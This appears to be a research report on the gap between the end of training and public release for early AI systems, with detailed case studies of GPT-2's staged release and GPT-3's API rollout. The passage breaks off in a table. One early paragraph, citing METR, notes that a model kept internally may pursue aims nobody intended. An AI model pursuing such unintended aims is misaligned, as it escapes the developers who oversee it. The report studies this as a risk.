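# How long AI systems waited between training and release before ChatGPT: GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's research systems

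## What the interval is and which dates define it

The interval is the time between the day a developer finishes training an AI system and the day it lets other people use it. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, this interval ran from weeks to years, and some systems never reached outsiders. Six systems from two laboratories show the range. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began at the end of 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and later added a commercial arm. DeepMind, in London, has belonged to Google since 2014.

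- GPT-2 (OpenAI) is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI put it out in four sizes, the smallest first.
- GPT-3 (OpenAI) is its much larger successor. Outsiders reached it through an API, an interface that sends their inputs to a model on the developer's computers.
- DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) makes pictures from a written description.
- AlphaGo (DeepMind) plays the board game Go, and beat professional players at it.
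- AlphaFold (DeepMind) predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.
- Gopher (DeepMind) is a language model larger than GPT-3, which DeepMind described in a paper and did not open to the public.

### How a finished system stays out of sight

All six systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work for current general-purpose models into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses a very large body of data. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data or with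 rewards for good outputs, and keep testing until it meets their specification. AlphaGo and AlphaFold were trained by their own methods, but they also ended up as fixed weights with software around them.

Those weights are a file on the developer's machines. The developer can run the model from the day the file is complete without telling anyone outside. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks systems by how much of them outsiders can access. The most closed systems on her scale are known only to a select group inside the developer, "even after full training". A system can stay at that stage for months for ordinary reasons: the developer is testing the model, building filters and a product around it, writing the paper, or guarding a trade secret. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4, a later model, available internally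 for six months before releasing it.

The interval matters because it shortens the time everyone else has to react. Suppose a model can find holes in widely used software on the day its training ends, and a hostile group will have a similar model eighteen months later. The people who would have to patch that software can start only when they hear of the ability, so if the developer announces it after six months, they have twelve months left. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives a milder example, in which people are easier to mislead if they don't know that photorealistic image generators exist and so haven't learned to distrust pictures. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, adds that some harms need no release at all, since thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model may pursue aims that nobody intended.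 In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, some perhaps for as long as they are in use. Co-author Marius Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, has since written that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

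How much of the interval counts as lost warning depends on what happens in it. METR concedes that secrecy itself gives some protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each wait for a substitute for a withheld model. Withholding gives an advantage in access to whichever group finds a substitute sooner. In the paper's baseline, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, but these figures are the paper's modeling inputs, not measurements. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a larger gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that abilities will outrun society's capacity to react. Reading about a model gives less warning than trying it, so a single "release date" is not enough to define the interval.

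### The five dates

Each of the following dates belongs to one particular version of a system.

- Finished training (T): the day on which the developer stopped updating the weights of the version in question.
- Announcement (A): the day of the developer's first public statement that the system exists, with results.
- First outside access (E): the first day on which people outside the developer and its contracted testers could use the system.
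- Open access (G): the day from which anyone in a supported country could use it without the developer selecting them.
- Weights release (W): the day from which people could download the trained parameters, which is another name for the weights.

T is the hardest date to determine, because developers test a model, train it some more and test again. Pistillo describes GPT-4's six months before release as internal availability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes them as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. If the iteration included further training, the released weights were less than six months old, and the interval for that version was shorter than usually stated. One researcher in the same study expected developers to train a large base model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models distilled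 from it (trained on its outputs). The base model would then have a T but no E, and subtracting its T from a distilled model's E would mix up two systems.

T does not mark the start of use inside the developer either. Pistillo records that Anthropic let its staff use snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Researchers also disagree about what "internal deployment" means. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, even if the public can use the same model. Stix and colleagues apply it only to models used exclusively inside the developer. The interval between the dates above does not depend on either definition, because it measures how long outsiders lacked a finished system, regardless of how staff used it.

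E and G fall on different dates when a developer first admits people from a waiting list or by application. The proviso about supported countries is needed because companies do not open everywhere at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by four companies, starts from the fact that some models reached those markets late or never. A user in an unsupported country may wait well past G. The developer does not always choose W. Solaiman recounts that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. People who download a large model's weights may also be unable to run it, since large models need hardware that few people own. Commey's model therefore allows a separate lag between the release of weights and the day a given group can use them.

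### The intervals, and what to do when T is uncertain

Four differences between these dates do most of the work:

- A − T, the training-to-announcement interval, is the time during which the developer had a finished system and had not told the public.
- E − A is the wait between hearing of the system and the first outside use.
- E − T, the training-to-access interval, is the whole wait for the first outsiders.
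- G − T is the whole wait for everyone else in a supported country.

The first three fit together: E − T = (A − T) + (E − A).

Announcements and openings leave public traces. The end of training seldom does, and the evidence often yields only an early bound L, before which training cannot have ended, and a late bound U, by which it must have ended. So L ≤ T ≤ U. Taking away a later date leaves a smaller difference, which reverses the order:

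E − U ≤ E − T ≤ E − L

This is a bounded interval of width U − L, however long the wait was. The same inequality holds with A or G in place of E. If E is also known only to lie between E₁ and E₂, the interval runs from E₁ − U to E₂ − L, and its width grows to (U − L) + (E₂ − E₁).

Alder is a hypothetical model whose dates all fall in one 365-day year. Its training data include a web page from 1 March (day 60), and a test log shows the final weights running on 10 May (day 130). The developer announces Alder on 9 June (day 160), admits selected applicants from 19 July (day 200) and all applicants from 27 October (day 300), and never publishes the weights.

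| Interval | If training ended on 10 May | If training ended on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| A − T | 30 days | 100 days |
| E − A | 40 days | 40 days |
| E − T | 70 days | 140 days |
| G − T | 170 days | 240 days |

Now suppose that ten outside companies had been using Alder in a quiet trial since 25 May (day 145), fifteen days before the announcement. E moves back to that day. E − A becomes −15 days, and E − T falls to between 15 and 85 days. The sum still works: at the late bound, 30 − 15 = 15. The minus sign is not a mistake. It means that some outsiders had their hands on the system before the public had heard of it. (If the ten companies were contracted testers, they do not count, and E stays at 19 July.)

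The window for T is 70 days wide in both versions of the story. If access came in July, the longest possible wait is twice the shortest, but if it came in May, the longest is nearly six times the shortest. T therefore needs a precise date only when the interval is short.

### Data cutoffs and systems that never came out

For language models, the usual early bound on T is the data cutoff, the date of the latest material in the training data. T must fall after the cutoff, but how long after varies because the developer still has to clean the data, pre-train and post-train. According to *No News is Good News* (2021), GPT-3 learned from web pages that the archive Common Crawl collected from 2016 to 2019, so its training ended no earlier than the last of those collections.

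Outsiders can also estimate a cutoff from a model's behaviour, with mixed results. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked which month's version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles each model predicted best. Models trained on a dataset with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia matched that month. The RedPajama models, whose data held a copy from 2023, matched 2019. The researchers traced such mismatches to old text in new web scrapes and to faulty removal of duplicates. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date after which the answers suddenly got worse. They estimated a cutoff of September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI had declared July 2024.

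An estimate that is too early widens the window for T but does not make it wrong. Models behind an API are riskier to date this way because the developer can swap in newer weights after launch. Someone who tests the service a year later may then set the early bound after the original version finished training. For this reason, Pęzik and colleagues treat the release date as a hard upper limit on the cutoff only for models with downloadable weights.

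In this report, a system counts as never released if something newer superseded it before outsiders could use it. Such a system has no E, so E − T is undefined rather than zero. A − T may still exist if the developer announced the system, and one can still give a minimum for how long outsiders had waited by a given later date. Anyone who averages over systems has to decide how to handle these cases. They are hard to identify when a system is announced because, as Pistillo points out, a developer's exclusive use can be temporary or permanent, and outsiders cannot tell which.

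### Which records can date what

The developer's own announcements give the exact date of A, and often of E and G too, because a company that opens a service wants people to use it. They rarely give a date for T.

The date on a model card is only a rough guide to T without an explanation of what the date means. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards, short documents that accompany trained models, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The proposed cards have a "model date" field, described as "When was the model developed?" Because development takes months, a month given in that field could be the end of training, some earlier point or the release.

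Other records help date research systems. Many scientific journals print the day they received a manuscript. The weights behind its results already existed by then, so the "received" date is the latest possible date for T, unless results from a newer version were added during review. A match against a human player gives the same kind of bound for the version that played, and a match held in private can fall well before A. In a blind assessment, organisers hand out problems with unpublished answers and collect entries by a deadline. That deadline is the latest possible date for T for the version behind the entry. The format is also good evidence of ability, because the entrants had no published answers to look up.

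Sometimes the only direct evidence for T is what staff said later in interviews, talks or papers. These accounts tend to be vague, because people recall a month rather than a day, and they may call a model finished when pre-training ended, even though post-training continued. It is usually safer to treat such a remark as a bound on T than as its exact date.

Replications, in which another group builds a system of about the same ability, limit how long the first developer had the ability to itself, but they put no useful limits on T. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives 23 months from GPT-3's publication to a successful explicit replication by Meta. OpenAI's full lead over that replication was therefore 23 months plus the time between finishing GPT-3 and publishing the paper.

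## GPT-2: OpenAI's record of its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and put its largest version up for download on 5 November. In February, May, August and November it explained in public what it was holding back and why, so outsiders can date nearly every step except the end of training. The fullest account comes from Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report that OpenAI first issued in August and revised for the last release. (Its lead author is the Solaiman of the 2023 paper on release methods, who worked at OpenAI at the time.)

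OpenAI trained GPT-2 on one task, predicting the next word, using about 8 million web pages. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, where other users had voted for the links. The model could continue an opening in the same style for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI wrote that getting a good sample took a few tries, that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

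### Four sizes, four dates

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that came with the announcement, describes four models of one design that differ mainly in their number of parameters. OpenAI released them in order of size: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The paper gives the sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million, and the first two figures remained in use as names, so "GPT-2 345M" and "GPT-2 355M" are the same model. In a note in its *gpt-2* code repository, OpenAI attributes the discrepancy to an error in the original count.

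OpenAI published the weights for each model size with no waiting list, so first outside access, open access and the release of the weights all happened on the same day for that size.

Two of the four release days are harder to establish. A feed entry for OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) dates the August release to the 20th. OpenAI announced the May release in an update to its February post, headed only "May 2019", which said that OpenAI staff would be at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, "next week". ICLR opened on Monday 6 May that year, which puts the release between 1 and 5 May. Solaiman and colleagues refer once to a "mid-May release", but the update is better evidence because they were writing months later.

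GPT-2's release date can correctly be given as either 14 February or 5 November, 264 days later, depending on which models the name covers. Radford and colleagues use "GPT-2" only for the largest model, which OpenAI declined to release on 14 February and released on 5 November. OpenAI's later documents use the name for all four sizes, whose release began on 14 February.

The largest model is the better choice for judging how long OpenAI held back its most capable version, because the larger models performed better. In LAMBADA, one of the paper's tests, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a person needs a long stretch of the preceding text to guess it. From smallest to largest, the four models got 46, 55, 60 and 63 percent right. The previous record, from a slightly different form of the test, was 59 percent. The models released publicly in February and May fell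 short of that record, and the August release was the first to pass it.

### When training ended

OpenAI's announcements and its November report do not give the date it stopped training any of the four models. Radford and colleagues used a preliminary version of WebText, their collection of web pages, with no links from after December 2017, so training ended no earlier than about 31 December 2017. It ended no later than the announcement on 14 February 2019, since the paper contains test results for all four sizes. These dates are 410 days apart.

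The true date probably lies in the later part of the window. GPT-2 is an enlarged version of GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2018, and the second-smallest of the four models matches the largest version of BERT, a Google model from October 2018, in size. If OpenAI chose that size to allow a comparison, it trained the model in the last months of 2018 or later, but it could also have noticed the match afterwards. The paper also reports results on a question-answering test that it cites to 2019, which suggests that testing continued until shortly before the announcement, but testing can follow training by any length of time, so this does not move the early bound. These clues are too weak to replace the 410 days.

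Radford and colleagues note that all four models were still improving with more training, so OpenAI chose to stop. Solaiman and colleagues give no indication that OpenAI resumed training after February. They say the larger models already existed then and that OpenAI withheld them from that point on.

| Size | First reported as | Weights released (2019) | Days after announcement | Days after end of training |
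|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 14 February | 0 | 0 to 410 |
| 355 million | 345 million | 1–5 May | 76 to 80 | 76 to 490 |
| 774 million | 762 million | 20 August | 187 | 187 to 597 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | 5 November | 264 | 264 to 674 |

The largest model was released 264 days after it was announced. Those days make up at least 39 percent of the wait between training and release, and possibly all of it. From February, the public knew that the model existed, could read a paper about it and could try a weaker version.

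### What OpenAI held back, and who could get at it

In February OpenAI published the smallest model, the code for generating text with it, and the paper. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and WebText. It said it was worried that people would use the larger models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

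The February post contains no schedule. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in the May update, which defines it as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people can assess each one before the next comes out. In August, OpenAI still wrote only that it planned to release the largest model "in a few months" and that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change this plan. The nine-month wait resulted from several decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known in February how long it would be.

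OpenAI's May release included a dataset of the models' writing, with about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling setting. It covered the two sizes that OpenAI was still withholding, so outsiders could study what the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote six months before they could run it. Until then, they couldn't give it their own prompts or train it further on their own texts, which someone planning to misuse it would want to do.

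Selected researchers got more than samples. OpenAI wrote in May that it was sharing the two largest models with partners, and by August it had named four institutions:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation from language models.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2.
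- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs that bring out a model's prejudices.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still spot GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a particular subject.

Solaiman and colleagues write that partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to it, or both. According to the summary of the agreement, a partner could use the model only for purposes both sides had approved, could not pass it on, and had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks. The partner also had to give OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Each agreement took a long time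 to negotiate, and some of the organisations that talked to OpenAI never became partners.

These researchers worked under contract, so their access does not count as first outside access. If it did, first access to the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have come by early May, and the wait after the announcement would be about 80 days instead of 264.

A developer that chooses its own examiners and reads their papers before publication has considerable influence over what they report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommends audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering outputs without fear of losing access. The clause in OpenAI's agreement that restricted refusals to safety grounds was a partial safeguard, but OpenAI decided what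 counted as a safety ground.

### The evidence on believable text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. One group of people read the original and three others read machine-written versions. Their article, reprinted in Al Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, reports that 72 percent of one group found its machine-written version credible, compared with 83 percent of the group that read the original. OpenAI cited both figures in August.

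A person had picked the samples, so the 72 percent measures the combined work of the model and a human editor. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported other figures for hand-picked stories, about 66 percent for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75 percent for each of the two larger models. The larger models' results were statistically indistinguishable from those for real Times articles. The experimenters had kept the three or four most readable of 20 outputs from each model. The two sets of figures are not interchangeable, but in both, most readers believed the machine-written text.

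Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text. Two hundred people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales of one to four. Kreps and McCain summed the ratings and rescaled them to a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The last two did not differ significantly, though the largest model received 19 perfect scores and the 774-million model 14.

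Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the story had no human author. One respondent, who read a story generated by the 355-million-parameter model, noted that it mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

In its November post, OpenAI gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to be more inclined to release the largest model. That is reasonable, but it compares the model only with one OpenAI had already released, and judging each model this way can make every step look small even if the total increase is large. The significant jump came between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI released the 774-million model in August, before the October write-up of this study. In its August post, OpenAI also wrote that the findings on convincing text made it "generally more cautious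 about releasing language models".

The design also has limits. All the stories continued the opening of one article, the researchers tested the models one after another rather than side by side, and the published averages include no score for a real article. People may also believe a story without changing their minds. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), the journal version of this research, found that reading such text did little to change people's policy views. Brundage worked at OpenAI, so that study was not fully independent of the company.

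### Detectors

Software that reliably recognised GPT-2's text would reduce the danger from fake articles and spam. OpenAI's first detector, from May, counted words and pairs of words. On text that was half human and half machine, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, it was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest. When the model could pick only from the 40 most likely next words, which makes its text more predictable, those figures rose to 97 and 93 percent. Further training of GPT-2 on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy to 76 percent. By November OpenAI had built a stronger detector on RoBERTa, another language model, which was about 95 percent accurate on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

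OpenAI thought a working detection system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The difference between 95 and 99.9 percent matters because machine-written text was rare. Suppose a website receives a million human posts and 10,000 synthetic ones, and the detector is equally accurate on both. At 95 percent, it flags 9,500 synthetic posts and 50,000 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human. At 99.9 percent, it flags 9,990 synthetic posts and 1,000 human ones. OpenAI therefore wanted detectors to work alongside human judgment and metadata, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

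The Middlebury researchers found that text from specialised models was harder to detect. They trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), and the resulting text kept to each ideology's vocabulary and themes, with occasional lapses. In a small sample, GROVER, a detector built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of this text. But it correctly labelled nearly all the human text, so if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts as machine-written, that could justify suspicion.

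The only partner research in the November report's appendices is Middlebury's work and the Cornell study. OpenAI says in the report that the Oregon and Texas projects were still under way, which means it released the largest model without waiting for final results from all four partners.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI sorted people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups by skill: people with few resources, programmers who could build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state-backed hackers. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some discussion of misuse, which had declined by the May release, and a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of the technology. By November, OpenAI had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code,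 documentation or instances of misuse.

This is fair evidence about amateurs who plan in public forums, but almost none about state-backed hackers, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Even with more monitoring, OpenAI could not have learned before November how the public would misuse the largest model, because outsiders could use it only if OpenAI had given them access or they had built their own. The 774-million-parameter model had been available for 77 days when OpenAI released the largest one.

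### The dispute over withholding it

Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI's announcement doesn't use those words, but critics accused the company of presenting a larger version of a known design as a menace to get publicity. Parts of the announcement lend some support to this criticism. OpenAI described text of "unprecedented quality", showed samples that staff had chosen by hand, and ended its discussion of release strategy by noting that it was hiring. But it also disclosed the hand selection in a footnote, listed the model's failures and expressed doubt about its decision. Documents like these can't establish OpenAI's motives.

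Solaiman and colleagues believe that media attention after the first release prompted the talk of misuse on the forums. The warning therefore seems to have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about, but they lacked the skill to do much and lost interest within about three months.

Other critics focused less on OpenAI's motives than on who lost out. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it, but thought the arguments for release had received too little careful attention. The GROVER team later made a more specific case. They found that their largest text generator could recognise its own kind of output with 92 percent accuracy, and argued that publishing large generators helps defenders.

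OpenAI accepted that release had these benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is complete. Its own experiments gave the critics some support. Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on small models' text did worse on text from large ones. A researcher with only the February model was therefore badly placed to prepare for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The output dataset released in May solved much of this problem, but defenders had no large-model text for the first two and a half months. OpenAI could have published those samples on the first day without giving anyone the model.

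OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without causing disaster. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It held that weighing possible misuse before publishing was the only sustainable path for developers, but left open how long any particular delay should last.

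For the first six months, the record mostly supports OpenAI's claim that withholding GPT-2 would slow the spread of similar models. Critics called the delay pointless because other groups could build the same thing. OpenAI had anticipated this objection in February, when it wrote that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, but that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a full-size model. Some of those groups were holding back for similar reasons, so OpenAI's example may have mattered as much as its secrecy. However, Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replications had got.

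The claim is weaker for the autumn. In its November post, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". So for part of the 77 days between the third and fourth releases, people could get a model of that size elsewhere. The 264 days may therefore overstate how long safety concerns delayed GPT-2, since OpenAI was also finishing a demonstration during that period.

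## GPT-3: from paper to private beta to open API

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, less than seven months after it finished releasing GPT-2. The new model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI never offered its weights for download. Outsiders used the model through an API, and until November 2021 OpenAI selected who could have access. The length of the wait therefore varied by user, whereas for GPT-2 it had varied by model size.

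### The dates

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) announced GPT-3 and gave its results. The accompanying code repository, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), confirms the date, since a copy saved on 3 June shows that the first files went up on 28 May. They include samples of the model's writing and some of the test data, but no weights. By 3 June, OpenAI had already made the repository read-only.

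On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced the API and invited people to request access to a private beta, a trial for selected users. It dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, allowing developers in supported countries to sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) gives the same date and lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries still excluded.

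| Step | Date | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 28 May 2020 | 0 |
| API announced, requests open | 11 June 2020 | 14 |
| Waiting list removed | 18 November 2021 | 539 |
| Weights release | never | none |

After the announcement, selected users waited two weeks for access and everyone else waited almost eighteen months. Writers who give GPT-3 a single release date often don't say which step they mean. On the day the waiting list ended, VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* described the model as "publicly available since 2020". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* dates OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, which matches none of the steps above.

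The 14-day figure is less exact than the 539-day one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* names eight companies that piloted the API before its launch, including Reddit, Quizlet and the chatbot maker Replika, and says researchers at institutions such as the Middlebury Institute did too. The researchers may have worked under contract, as Middlebury's had with GPT-2, but the companies were prospective customers and count as outsiders, so outside access began before 11 June. If the pilot used GPT-3 and began before 28 May, the interval from announcement to access is negative. Someone with no prior connection to OpenAI who applied on 11 June got access on a later day. Fourteen days is best read as the maximum wait for the first outsiders and the minimum for an ordinary applicant.

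### What early users could do, and how access widened

A user of the API typed in some text and the model continued it. GPT-3 stood out from GPT-2 for how well it could pick up a task from a few examples in that text, with no change to its weights. For instance, if the text included an ungrammatical sentence and its correction, GPT-3 would correct the next sentence. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-3 scored 76 percent without examples and 86 percent with them, compared with 63 percent for the largest GPT-2. It added two-digit numbers without error and got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right and could not reverse the letters of a word.

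Beta users tried GPT-3 on ordinary work, including business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code, according to *Generation Text*, an article on their reactions. One venture capitalist used the model to help write an investment memo and said he was "truly amazed". An executive at another firm gave it a headline and a one-sentence summary, and got back a convincing blog post in which GPT-3 compared itself to bitcoin. The newsletter Dynamically Typed adds that the model could sort loose text into tables and turn plain English into commands for a computer's command line. People chose which demonstrations to show, so these examples are evidence of what the model could do at its best but little evidence of how often it failed. People on the waiting list could read about the results but could not check them.

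Developers had to apply for access to the API. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* describes a form that asked for the applicant's background and reasons, after which OpenAI admitted developers in batches and watched how they used the service. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported at launch that the beta would be free and last two months. The free period may have been that short, but OpenAI went on selecting applicants for another fifteen months. By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications. A separate programme for academics also had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI wrote that it was starting with "a very limited number" of them and favouring work on fairness and representation.

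OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), dated 25 March, reported more than 300 applications built on GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers on the company's platform, and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. It appeared 301 days after the paper and 238 days before the waiting list ended. By then, many people who had never applied for access could use GPT-3 through other developers' products. They could use it only for what those products allowed, so they did not have open access in the sense of being able to give the model any input they liked. Still, the 539 days between the paper and the end of the waiting list overstate how long the general public went without any contact with the model.

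When OpenAI opened access to the GPT-3 API in November 2021, developers could experiment at once, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. On the same day, it published a clearer list of forbidden content, which included hate speech, spam, malware and anything meant to influence the political process. It also banned adult content, saying its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

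OpenAI attributed the timing of the API's opening to progress with safeguards, citing models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, review before launch and monitoring for misuse. This is plausible, since most of these safeguards did not exist in June 2020. But the announcement contains no figures on how much misuse OpenAI had found or how well the filter worked, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards became good enough in November 2021 or months earlier. The waiting list could also have been due to a shortage of computing capacity.

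### When training ended

The paper gives no date for the end of training. The largest part of the training data came from 41 monthly collections of the web archive Common Crawl, "covering 2016 to 2019". Assuming one collection a month, 2016 to 2018 can account for only 36 of them, so at least five must date from 2019, and the last from May 2019 or later. Training ended after that and before the paper appeared, a window of 393 days counting from 1 May 2019.

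Two details in the paper make it unsafe to read "2016 to 2019" as running to the end of December 2019, which would shorten the window to 149 days. Brown and colleagues write that the makers of PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, released its test questions after OpenAI had built the training set. The paper cites PIQA to 2019, and if the questions also came out that year, OpenAI had stopped collecting web pages before the year ended. The researchers also ran an experiment on machine-written news, for which they needed stories that the model had not seen. For one version they used Reuters stories from late 2019, which would be an odd choice if the training data ran through December. Neither detail is proof, because a test can come out later than the paper that describes it, and the researchers could have checked whether individual stories were in the training data.

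Training took time after the data were ready. Brown and colleagues put the computing for the largest model at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. They used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, but do not state how large a part. The run would have lasted 36 days if the hardware had sustained 100 petaflop/s, and 91 days at 40 petaflop/s. Training therefore probably ended some months after the last web page in the data was collected, but nobody can give a firm date without knowing the size of the cluster.

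Another clue is a mistake OpenAI made in preparing the training data. The company had meant to remove passages that overlapped with the tests it would later use to measure the model, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The researchers discovered this when they checked for overlaps, and wrote that retraining was not feasible because of the cost. They dropped several tests from the paper, including one built from children's books, because the model had seen almost all of the material.

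The largest model took about 88 percent of the computing used for the eight sizes of GPT-3 in the paper, so repeating the run would have been expensive. The bug shows that OpenAI did not make a corrected version shortly before publication. The results come from one set of weights, produced by one long run. The bug also suggests a gap between training and announcement, since the researchers had to build a clean version of each test and compare scores after finding it. But OpenAI could have noticed the bug while the run was still going, when most of the money was already spent, so it does not establish a date.

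Other work in the paper also needed the finished model. OpenAI measured it on dozens of tests and recruited more than 800 people for the experiments on news stories. One of those experiments used headlines from early 2020, so someone ran GPT-3 after those headlines appeared, but it's unclear how long after, and the weights could have been finished before then. All this testing makes it very unlikely that OpenAI announced GPT-3 on the day training ended. The testing seems to have taken at least several weeks.

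| Interval | Shortest | Longest, if web data ended in May 2019 | Longest, if web data ended on 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to announcement | 0 days | 393 days | 149 days |
| Training to 11 June 2020 | 14 days | 407 days | 163 days |
| Training to open access | 539 days | 932 days | 688 days |

As with the hypothetical Alder, not knowing when training ended matters most where the wait was short. On the wider window, the longest possible wait until the private beta on 11 June is 29 times the shortest, but the longest possible wait until open access is less than twice the shortest.

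*The GPT-3 Family* lists an OpenAI model called "cushman:2020-05-03", which might move the end of the window some weeks earlier. If the date in the name is when OpenAI fixed that model's weights, at least one model in this family was complete 25 days before the paper was published. But the date could equally be when somebody loaded the model onto a server, and the name does not belong to the 175-billion-parameter model. An outside estimate that the paper could have appeared four months earlier also falls inside the window.

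OpenAI has replaced the original GPT-3 base models with a newer one, *davinci-002*, so questioning the current service will not show where the original models' knowledge ends. OpenAI's documentation gives *davinci-002* a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021, fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper.

### Whose testimony could narrow the window

When people who worked on GPT-3 recall a date, how reliable it is depends on what they were in a position to know. The GPT-3 paper helps in judging this because it ends with a list of who did what.

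| Missing date | People with direct knowledge | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Last web collection | Ben Mann and Alec Radford, who collected and filtered the data | A list of the 41 collections |
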